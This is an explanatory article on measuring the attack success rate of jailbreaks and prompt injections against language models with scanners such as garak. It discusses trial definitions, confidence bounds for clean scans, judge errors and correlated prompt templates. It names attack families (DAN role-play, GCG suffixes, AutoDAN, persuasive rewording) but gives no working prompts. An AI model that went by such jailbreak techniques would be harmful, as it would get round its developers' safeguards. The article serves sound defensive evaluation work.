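# What a low attack success rate against a fixed prompt corpus shows about robustness

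## What an attack success rate on a fixed corpus measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack trials against an AI system that count as successful. Security teams compute it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. They often use a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends the model a stored set of known attack texts and reports how many worked. A low ASR on that set does not by itself show that the system is robust, meaning that it would hold up against people who set out to break it, because they might use attacks that are not in the set.

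Scanners mostly store two kinds of attack text, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user sends to try to get a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Many are long role-play texts, such as the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family, which online communities write and improve. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker places in material the model processes for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved file. It succeeds when the model follows those instructions instead of those from its developer or user.

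People distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection in different ways. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected when NIST, the US standards institute, classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The dispute matters little for computing a success rate, since both kinds of attack end with a response that a person or an automated system has to judge.

### One scan, step by step

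garak is an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a tool that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies. In garak, "probes" send prompts and "detectors" analyse the responses.

One of garak's probes holds about 700 known jailbreaks from the wild. Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024) collected and studied prompts of this kind in *Do Anything Now*. The default version of the probe uses a subset, with a configurable cap of 256 prompts. In the terms defined in garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the probe sends each prompt to a "generator", a wrapper around the system under test that passes the prompt on and collects the response. A detector then scores each response between 0 and 1. For this probe, it looks for a refusal message and gives a higher score if there is none. According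 to garak's *Scan evaluation*, an evaluator then counts every score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, and the report gives the share of hits.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a garak run of this probe against rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI. The model passed 95 of 256 trials. The other 161 were hits, which gives an ASR of 63%.

The detector, which papers often call a judge, can be a string search, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Its definition of success can be narrow. Some of garak's detectors for DAN prompts only search the response for a marker such as "[DAN]", which shows that the model has taken on the persona. In a sample run described in garak's *Reading the results*, two keyword detectors checked the same 20 outputs from GPT-2, an early language model. One flagged none and the other flagged three, giving rates of 0% and 15%.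 These detectors looked for different kinds of offensive word, but detectors with the same job also disagree. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines that disagreement.

Users can set how many responses the scanner collects per prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. garak's core configuration currently sets the number at five, although the project description on the Python Package Index still lists ten as the default. The developers advise people in a hurry to collect at least two, because with a single response garak can miss behaviour that appears only some of the time.

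In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better than a lower one, but the scores have no normalised scale, and nobody can meaningfully compare scores from different probes. This modesty seems right for a tool meant to find weaknesses, but these caveats are easily lost when someone quotes a score on a slide.

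The 700 jailbreaks are a fixed corpus, meaning a set of attack prompts that people wrote before the test and that nobody changes in response to the system tested. An attacker revises an adaptive attack to suit the defense, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. garak includes both kinds. Its AutoDAN probe generates new jailbreaks over up to 25 rounds of mutation and selection and stops when one succeeds, while another probe replays prompts from an earlier AutoDAN search. By default, garak enables the replay but not the live search. Although an optimisation process produced the stored prompts, they still count as a fixed corpus because that process was not run against the system under test.

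### What counts as one trial

The definition of ASR is short:

ASR = number of successful trials ÷ number of trials

The attack success rate depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a run has ten prompts, five aimed at one harmful goal (say, a working phishing page) and five at another. The scanner collects five responses to each prompt, 50 in all. The detector marks three hits, which come from two different prompts, both aimed at the phishing page.

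| One trial is | It succeeds if | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| a response | the detector marks it as a hit | 3 of 50 = 6% |
| a prompt | at least one of its five responses is a hit | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| an attack goal | at least one response to any of its prompts is a hit | 1 of 2 = 50% |

All three figures correctly describe the same run. The gap between them can be wider. garak's *Reporting* gives an example with five prompts and five responses to each, where the rate is 20% per response and 100% per prompt. The developers added the per-prompt figure because they think the per-response figure understates the risk, since an attacker can retry a jailbreak that works on only one reply in five.

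Research papers have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rates that papers report are usually shares of goals met, not shares of attacks that worked. They analyze a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta. GCG, which searches for a suffix to append to the request, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control the model's word choice, scored 89%. The experimenters ran the GCG search and then took one response per goal. For Generation Exploitation, they took 392 responses per goal (eight under each of 49 settings), used a scoring model to select the most promising one, and counted the goal as met if that response passed the judge.

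With so many tries, a goal hardly needs a good attack. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried the plainest possible attack, asking repeatedly with no jailbreak at all. On 160 supposedly harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat had a published rate of 31% with one response per request; when they drew 50 responses per request at a setting that makes the output very random, the rate was 83%. (They also argue that many of those 160 requests are harmless, so neither number says much about danger.)

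The denominator can also change in less visible ways. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, describes an ASR that excludes all requests that ended in an error. garak likewise drops outputs that its detectors cannot score. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell how many attacks reached the model and got an answer.

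### Three target quantities

Even if the report states the trial clearly, it still has to establish what the rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate and the quantity being estimated. The measured ASR is the estimate, and the unknown rate that the tester wants to learn is what statisticians call the estimand, referred to here as the target quantity. To define it, the tester has to specify what truly counts as success, which distribution of attack goals is of interest, and under what conditions the attacker works. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often skip this step and go straight from a loose idea of "safety" to a table of percentages.

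The attack success rate from a scan of a fixed corpus could measure at least three quantities. Here, p(x) is the chance that a single response to prompt x is a genuine success for the attacker.

- The **corpus rate** is the average of p(x) over the exact prompts in the corpus: (p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ)) ÷ n.
- The **population rate** is the average of p(x) over a wider population of prompts that the corpus is meant to represent, for example all jailbreaks that circulated on public forums in a given year.
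- The **best-attack rate** is the largest p(x) among all the attacks that an adversary with stated resources could find.

Even ordinary benchmarks require distinguishing the corpus rate from the population rate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), treats the two as separate quantities. In ExecutiveGov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar ones. These two quantities are usually enough for a test of arithmetic or medical knowledge, because nobody is picking the questions to make the model fail.

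An attacker chooses which prompts to send, so for most security decisions people care about the best-attack rate. That rate is a maximum, while the corpus rate and the population rate are averages. If you draw prompts at random from a population, the share that succeed will on average equal the population rate, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The best-attack rate, however, can depend on a single prompt so rare that adding it to the population or removing it leaves the average almost unchanged.

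Suppose 100 prompts in a population of one million work every time and the rest never do. The population success rate is 0.01%, but the best-attack rate is 100%. A tester who draws 520 prompts at random has about a 95% chance of seeing no successes, and would be right to report that the average rate is very low. An adversary who finds one of the 100 will reuse it rather than keep drawing at random, and may post it for others to use.

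Instead of sampling attacks, a tester can search for the most successful one, and earlier research on image classifiers came close to finding it. According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), that research usually limited the attacker to tiny changes in each pixel, and automated methods consistently found the worst case within that limit. With language models, researchers almost always let the attacker use any text. The search runs over discrete words, where gradient methods work badly, and as of 2025 people attacking by hand still outdid the automated methods. A search against a language model therefore gives the success rate of the best attack found so far, which is a lower bound on the best-attack rate. How far adaptive searches have raised that bound above the fixed-corpus rate for the same defenses has to be measured.

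The definition needs its "stated resources" because without some limit on what counts as an attack, the maximum becomes trivial. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text the attacker has already written. The model's compliance tells a tester nothing about its weaknesses. A tester who reports a best-attack rate has to state which attacks are allowed, how much access the adversary has and how long the adversary may try.

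### A scan with no hits

In a hypothetical scan, a team sends 520 stored jailbreak and prompt injection texts to its assistant and collects one response to each. The detector marks no hits, so the ASR is 0 of 520. A clean scan is a run of a fixed corpus that records no hits.

With one response per prompt, the rates per response and per prompt are equal. The rate per goal is also zero, but it is based on fewer trials if several prompts have the same goal.

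The clean scan bears most directly on the corpus rate, since it tested the prompts in the corpus, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The team collected one response per prompt, which is below the minimum that garak's developers recommend. If one of the 520 prompts works on one reply in five and the others never work, a scan of this kind still has an 80% chance of coming back clean. With garak's default of five responses per prompt, that chance would fall to about 33%.

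The scan is informative about the population rate only if the 520 texts behave like a random sample from a population that the team can name. Corpora are seldom built this way. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes the usual route, in which someone finds an exploit in one model and the developers store it in garak to try on others. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating old mistakes, but it doesn't produce a random sample. The population also changes as the collection changes. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that no garak score is stable over time, and that the overall score of an unchanged system will most likely get worse with newer versions of the scanner.

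The clean scan sets no upper limit below 100% on the best-attack rate. A single hit would have set a lower limit. NVIDIA's researchers describe the same asymmetry when they write that a battery of existing prompts reveals weaknesses but "can never indicate security". Nobody wrote the 520 texts for this assistant or revised them after it refused.

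## Confidence bounds for zero or few hits

A scan with no hits in 520 prompts is compatible with many true rates. Such a result would almost never occur if the true rate were one in ten, but it would occur more often than not if the rate were one in a thousand. The tester can therefore rule out, with some confidence, only rates above an upper bound, which is the highest true rate still compatible with the observed hits at a stated confidence level. That level is 95% here unless the text gives another figure.

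### The rule of three

Suppose that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance p of a hit. One trial then produces no hit with probability 1 − p, and n trials all produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls as p rises, and the upper bound is the p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520, the bound is 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such scans would have zero hits.

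For small p, a shortcut called the "rule of three" puts p at roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At a rate of 3/n, the tester should expect three hits but will see none about one time in twenty.

The rule comes from medicine, where the hits are deaths or side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series recorded a major vascular injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The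 upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

| Prompts, no hits | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82% | 6.00% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many prompts, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used jailbreak datasets typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some evaluations use a subset of 40 or 50. If none of 40 prompts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 7.2%.

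The 5% is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general form of the bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the risk of error that the tester accepts and n is the number of trials. For 0 hits in 520 trials, the bound is 0.44% at 90% confidence and 0.88% at 99%.

### One hit or a few

The same reasoning works when the scan does find something. With k hits, the upper bound is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer hits falls to 5%:

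P(0 hits) + P(1 hit) + … + P(k hits) = 0.05

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation. With k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the formula for a clean scan. For one or more hits, standard statistical software solves the equation in one line. One hit in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.91%, and three hits give 1.48%.

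Testers often report a two-sided interval instead, with a lower limit as well as an upper one. The table compares three ways of calculating it for a scan of 520 prompts.

| Hits | ASR | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson | Textbook normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.71% | 0 to 0.73% | 0 to 0% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.005% to 1.07% | 0.03% to 1.08% | −0.18% to 0.57% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 0.12% to 1.68% | 0.20% to 1.68% | −0.07% to 1.23% |

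The textbook normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ n). When the ASR is zero, so is everything under the root. The interval then has no width, whether the tester sent five prompts or five million. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this failure in a formula that several recent papers on evaluating language models use or recommend. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.)

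The standard (Wald) interval is still unreliable when there are a few hits. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time at 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time at 592. Coverage drops because, from 592 trials on, a run with exactly one hit gives an interval that stops just short of 0.5%, and about 15% of runs have exactly one hit. A larger scan can therefore give a less reliable interval, at sizes close to those that security teams use.

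Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the collapse by computing the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the measured rate. The interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. For zero hits in n prompts, the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which simplifies to p ≤ 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84). With 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.73%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, reports Wilson intervals for its proportions, and *PACE* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, does so for its result against adaptive attacks.

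Statisticians disagree about which interval is best. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider the exact interval too wide. Brown and colleagues don't recommend the exact interval either. But their advice is mainly about two-sided intervals over the whole range of rates, and a low ASR is at the edge of that range. Brown and colleagues report that the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply in places very close to 0% and 100%, and they warn that one-sided intervals behave differently.

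If a scan of 520 prompts produces no hits, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.52%. A system whose true rate is just above that would still produce no hits 6.7% of the time, more than the nominal 5%. The exact bound never exceeds its nominal error rate when the trials are independent, so it seems the better choice for claiming that a rate is below some figure, even if it is a little wide.

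Calculating these bounds takes only two whole numbers, the hits and the trials, but developers rarely publish both. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine public safety disclosures for frontier models and found only one measure with an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful responses. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response that scorers rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The measured rate is 1.2%, with an exact two-sided interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so the interval applies to the rate per prompt. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, which is needed to calculate a rate per response.

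### What 95% confidence means

A clean scan has an upper bound of 0.57% one-sided and 0.71% two-sided. The two-sided method splits its 5% risk of error equally between a lower limit that is too high and an upper limit that is too low. After a clean scan the lower limit is zero whatever the method, so the half of the risk assigned to it is wasted. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this lower limit trivial in experiments where none of the sampled model outputs were harmful. A team that only wants to know how high the attack success rate could be should use the one-sided bound and label it one-sided.

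"95% confidence" describes the method used to calculate the bound. If many teams ran scans like this one and each calculated a bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate for the system that team scanned. This does not mean that, after a particular clean scan, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%.

Suppose a vendor runs the scan on 1,000 assistants, each with a true rate of 0.6%. About 44 of them pass with no hits, and their reports give an upper bound of 0.57%, which is below the true rate. The other 956 record at least one hit, so their upper bounds are 0.91% or higher, and all of these are correct. About 96% of the bounds are therefore correct, as intended, but someone who reads only the clean reports sees only incorrect bounds. Vendors are most likely to show customers the clean reports.

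Greenland, Senn and colleagues complain in *Statistical Tests, P-values, Confidence Intervals, and Power* that shortcut definitions of these terms are often "simply wrong, sometimes disastrously so". One safe way to report a scan with no hits is to say that if the true rate were above 0.57%, more than 95% of such scans would have produced at least one hit.

### Adding what the tester already believed

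The tester needs a Bayesian calculation to state the probability that the rate lies below a given figure. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible rates before the scan. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds u after n clean trials is (1 − u)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n, or about 3/(n + 1). For 520 prompts the bound is again 0.57%, and a tester who really held the uniform prior can conclude that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

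Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that few people would hold that prior about a rare medical event, since it puts half its weight on rates above 50%. They add that statisticians have several other priors meant to express ignorance. These usually give much the same answer once there is enough data, but not when no events have been observed, because the data then do not offset the prior's behaviour near zero. Under the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0% and 100%, the bound for 0 of 520 drops from 0.57% to 0.37%. Other priors in the same family can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

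Winkler and colleagues conclude that in such cases people should include what they already know in the prior. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with the old agent's risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

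The same lesson applies to scans, with two differences. High rates are more plausible for jailbreaks than for drug reactions, since most trials in the garak run against rnj-1-instruct were hits. Prior knowledge can also raise the bound. If earlier versions of the assistant complied with about 2% of such prompts, and the team counts this experience as 100 trials with two hits, its 95% bound after the clean scan is 0.76%, compared with 0.57% under a uniform prior. A team with a different history would get a different bound from the same scan, which is the usual objection to informative priors. The team can at least publish its prior so that others can replace it.

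Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious bound in later calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. The bound was higher than the best estimate, so it made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, an upper bound on an attack success rate is a worst case, and a risk model that needs an expected rate should not use the bound in its place.

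### How often a weak system passes

A tester can also use the formula to calculate how often a system with an assumed true rate p would pass n independent prompts with no hits. That probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 520 independent prompts with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%.

Kaur calls this the false-certification probability and calculates it for several scan sizes, including 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

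| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

In the first row, a system that fails on one prompt in a hundred has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean scan is strong evidence against a rate that high. Kaur stresses this in reply to critics who treat safety benchmarks as close to worthless. At a rate of one in ten thousand, however, 95% of systems pass, so a clean scan is very weak evidence against it. An assistant that handles a million such prompts a month would still allow about 100 successful attacks at that rate.

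### Choosing the number of prompts

Solving the zero-hit formula for n gives the size of scan needed to support a stated bound:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Claim, if there are no hits | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.5% | 598 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Carter and Woolson use the same calculation to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin may suffer permanent hearing loss. A trial of an added treatment needs seven patients to show with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%, provided none of them loses hearing.

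These figures are minimums because they allow no hits. A system with a true rate of 0.5% is below 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of producing no hits in 299 prompts. A team that wants to allow one hit should plan for 473 prompts and fix that rule before it starts. If it instead adds prompts after each hit and stops once the bound is low enough, the stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

Comparing two versions of a system takes far more data than bounding one version's rate below 1%, which took 299 prompts. Suppose the old version has a true rate of 1% and the new one 0.5%. With 299 prompts each, the expected counts are about 3 hits and 1.5. Chance alone makes the difference of 1.5 vary by about 2.1, the square root of 3 + 1.5, which is enough to hide the improvement. With 3,679 prompts each, the expected counts are about 37 and 18. The difference of 18 is roughly two and a half times its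 chance variation of 7.4, which is enough to detect it 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% test. Kaur gives the figure of 3,679, along with 4,670 prompts per version for a two-sided test. With 520 prompts per version, Kaur puts the chance of detecting the improvement at 23%.

The team can learn more from its prompts by sending the same ones to both versions and comparing the results prompt by prompt. *PACE* specifies an exact McNemar test for such comparisons. The test ignores prompts on which both versions had the same result and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. Suppose the old version had four hits in 520 and the new one has none. All four disagreements favour the new version, but four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. A two-sided test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to get below 5%. So a fall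 from four hits to none is weak evidence that the new version is better, even though the new version's own upper bound is low.

### What the calculation assumes

Every figure for a scan of n prompts depends on the trials being independent, meaning that once the true rate is known, one refusal doesn't change the probability of the next. Stored jailbreaks that share a template can easily violate this condition.

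If responses are independent, the 0.57% bound holds for the corpus rate, the average chance of success over the 520 stored prompts, even if some prompts are more effective than others. Such differences make a scan with no hits less likely than if every prompt had the average chance, so the bound is conservative. It applies only to the average, so the best prompt's success rate could be higher.

The bound extends to the population rate only if the prompts are also a random sample from a defined population. Each trial's chance of a hit then equals the population rate, whatever the mix of strong and weak prompts, so the formula applies unchanged. Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for a model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts, but caution that the real uncertainty is probably much higher, partly because new real-world prompts may come from a different distribution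 than the benchmark.

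## How missed hits, related prompts and repeated attempts change the bound

The 0.57% bound for the clean scan assumes that the detector recognises every successful attack and that the 520 prompts are independent trials. The bound is higher if the detector misses successes or if the prompts resemble each other. Repeated attempts don't change the bound, because it applies to a single response to each prompt, but they can turn a small success rate per response into a large chance of eventual success.

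### Successes that the detector misses

Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of detector errors in one line:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

- **E(ASR)** is the attack success rate that the scan would record on average.
- **α** is the true success rate, the share of responses that really give the attacker what they wanted. (It has nothing to do with the α that stood for an accepted risk of error in the general form of the bound.)
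- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the detector marks as hits.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as hits.

Suppose the detector catches 70% of successes and never raises a false alarm. The recorded rate is then 0.7 × α. The clean scan puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the recorded rate, so the bound on α is 0.57% ÷ 0.7, or 0.82%. Running 520 prompts with this detector gives about the same bound as running 364 prompts with a perfect one.

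False alarms don't require a higher bound, because they only add to the recorded rate. The true rate is still never more than the recorded rate divided by the TPR. But false alarms distort a scan with a few hits. If the true rate α is 0.5%, the TPR is 76.4% and the FPR is 2.3%, the scan will record a rate of 2.7% on average, and most of its hits will be false.

Several groups have published tests of their detectors against human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a set of three automated evaluators against 600 labelled responses. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a GPT-4 judge and a keyword search with the majority vote of three expert annotators. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 375 responses to combined text and image requests. *MLCommons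 Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports error rates for the best of its candidate evaluator ensembles. The last column of the table gives 0.57% divided by the true positive rate (TPR), which is 100% minus the share of successful attacks that the detector missed.

| Detector | Successes missed | False alarms | Bound for 0 of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*) | 7.9% | 8.9% | 0.62% |
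| GPT-4 (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*) | 13.2% | 4.8% | 0.66% |
| Keyword search (same source) | 13.2% | 53.2% | 0.66% |
| Evaluator ensemble (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*) | 16.4% | 37.9% | 0.69% |
| Three evaluators (*AI Security Leaderboard*) | 23.6% | 2.3% | 0.75% |

On these figures, correcting for missed hits changes the bound modestly. But a team that reports only its detector's overall agreement with human labels can hide how many hits the detector misses. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with human labels on 89% of the examples but missed almost a quarter of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those about biology. If a system's true attack success rate is 0.5%, a detector that never flags anything would agree with human labels 99.5% of the time.

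The false alarm rates in the table also make a scan with no hits unlikely. Even at the lowest FPR in the table, 2.3%, 520 failed attacks should produce about 12 false hits, and the chance of none is less than one in 100,000. A team that sees no hits should therefore doubt that the published error rates apply to its scan. Perhaps the assistant gave blunt refusals, which are easier to judge than the responses in the test sets. Or the team's detector may flag very little, in which case it probably also misses more successful attacks.

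TPR is likely to be lower on jailbreaks than on ordinary harmful responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that both automated judges and trained annotators find responses to jailbreaks harder to assess, particularly when the output is encoded or written as a story. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how judges perform when the attack, the target model or the data change. According to Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), it found that judges are on average only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations.

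In the worst case, a detector misses every successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison of two detectors on PAP, a jailbreak that rewords a harmful request as a persuasive appeal. The attack success rate was zero on every model tested when measured with a string search, but up to 43%, even on GPT models, when measured with another judge. Finding no hits with that string search would therefore be no evidence that a model resists PAP.

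A human audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) suggests how many successful attacks judges can miss. The paper's attack drew four million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and two judges, Granite and HarmBench, scored them. The auditors labelled 500 of the responses by hand, counting partial or degraded harmful content as harmful. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench only 30%. A true positive rate (TPR) of 30% would put the clean scan's bound at 1.9%.

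The auditors labelled 96 of the 3.8 million responses that both judges had passed, and found 3 harmful. If the same share of the whole group was harmful, the judges missed about 119,000 harmful responses. They flagged some 180,000 responses, but only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, so at most about 30,000 of those responses were harmful. The judges would have caught no more than a fifth of all the harmful responses. This estimate rests on only three responses, and the 95% interval for the share runs from 1% to 9%, but even at 1% the judges would have missed more harmful responses than they caught.

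The TPR is also an estimate. If the 70% comes from a test in which the detector caught 14 of 20 known successes, the 95% lower limit on the TPR is 49%, and the clean scan's bound rises from 0.82% to about 1.2%. The combined claim then has only 90% confidence, since either limit could be wrong. It would be simpler for a team with 520 responses to have someone read them all.

Human readers still need a definition of success. The *AI Security Leaderboard* annotators did not count a response as a jailbreak if it was generic, hedged or about a different harmful task. Kaur points out that the scoring rule determines what counts as a success, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline responses measures a different, higher rate. The correction by TPR makes sense only if the detector test and the security claim use the same definition.

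### Errors and empty responses

Some of the 520 prompts may never have received a proper answer. Suppose 52 requests timed out or returned an empty string, and the scanner logged them as passes. A search for a marker such as "[DAN]" does this automatically, because an empty string contains no marker. (A detector that looks for refusals would do the opposite and log the empty string as a hit.)

If the failures were unrelated to the prompts, the team can drop the 52 trials without answers and compute the bound from the remaining 468, which gives 0.64% instead of 0.57%. But they may well be related, because long role-play jailbreaks are more likely than short requests to hit a length limit or a timeout. The cautious calculation for the corpus rate treats all 52 as possible successes. The 468 answered prompts could contribute up to about three more on average, so the bound rises to 10.6%.

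An attempt blocked by an input filter counts as a failed attack if the filter also protects the deployed assistant, but an attempt stopped by a rate limit that applied only to the scanner's account should not be counted as one.

### Prompts that share a template

Many stored prompts are variants of one another, with the same role-play text wrapped around different requests. Suppose the 520 prompts are 26 templates with 20 variants each. An assistant that refuses one variant of a template is more likely to refuse the other 19, so the team learns less from each further refusal than from the first.

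The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly the results of two variants of the same template go together. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = 1 they always succeed or fail together. With m variants per template and an average success rate p, the number of successes in one template has the variance

m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p)

The first term is the variance for independent trials. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of variants, each of which adds a covariance of ρ·p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by the first term gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

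design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of independent trials is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 179 independent trials.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 437 | 0.68% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 179 | 1.7% |
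| 0.5 | 10.5 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 10.9% |

In the last row, the team has in effect tested 26 prompts. However many variants the team writes, the effective number of trials never exceeds the number of templates divided by ρ. With 26 templates and ρ = 0.1, that limit is 260, so the bound cannot fall below about 1.1%.

These bounds apply to the population rate and assume that the templates are a random sample of those in circulation. The corpus rate covers only the 520 stored prompts, and its bound stays at 0.57% if the responses are independent. In the extreme case where every variant of a template always works or always fails, the clean scan means the corpus rate is zero. The population rate could still be as high as 10.9%, because the team has tried only 26 templates.

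Between the two extremes the design effect is an approximation. It describes how much a count varies, while the zero-hit bound depends on the chance of one particular count. A fuller calculation needs a model of how success rates differ between templates. The usual choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each template draws its own success rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0% and 100% with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all m variants of a template fail is

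b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Each factor is larger than the one before because every failure makes it more likely that the template is weak. For 26 independent templates, the team raises this product to the 26th power and finds the average rate at which the result equals 5%. At ρ = 0.1, that rate is 1.06%, well below the 1.7% from the design effect.

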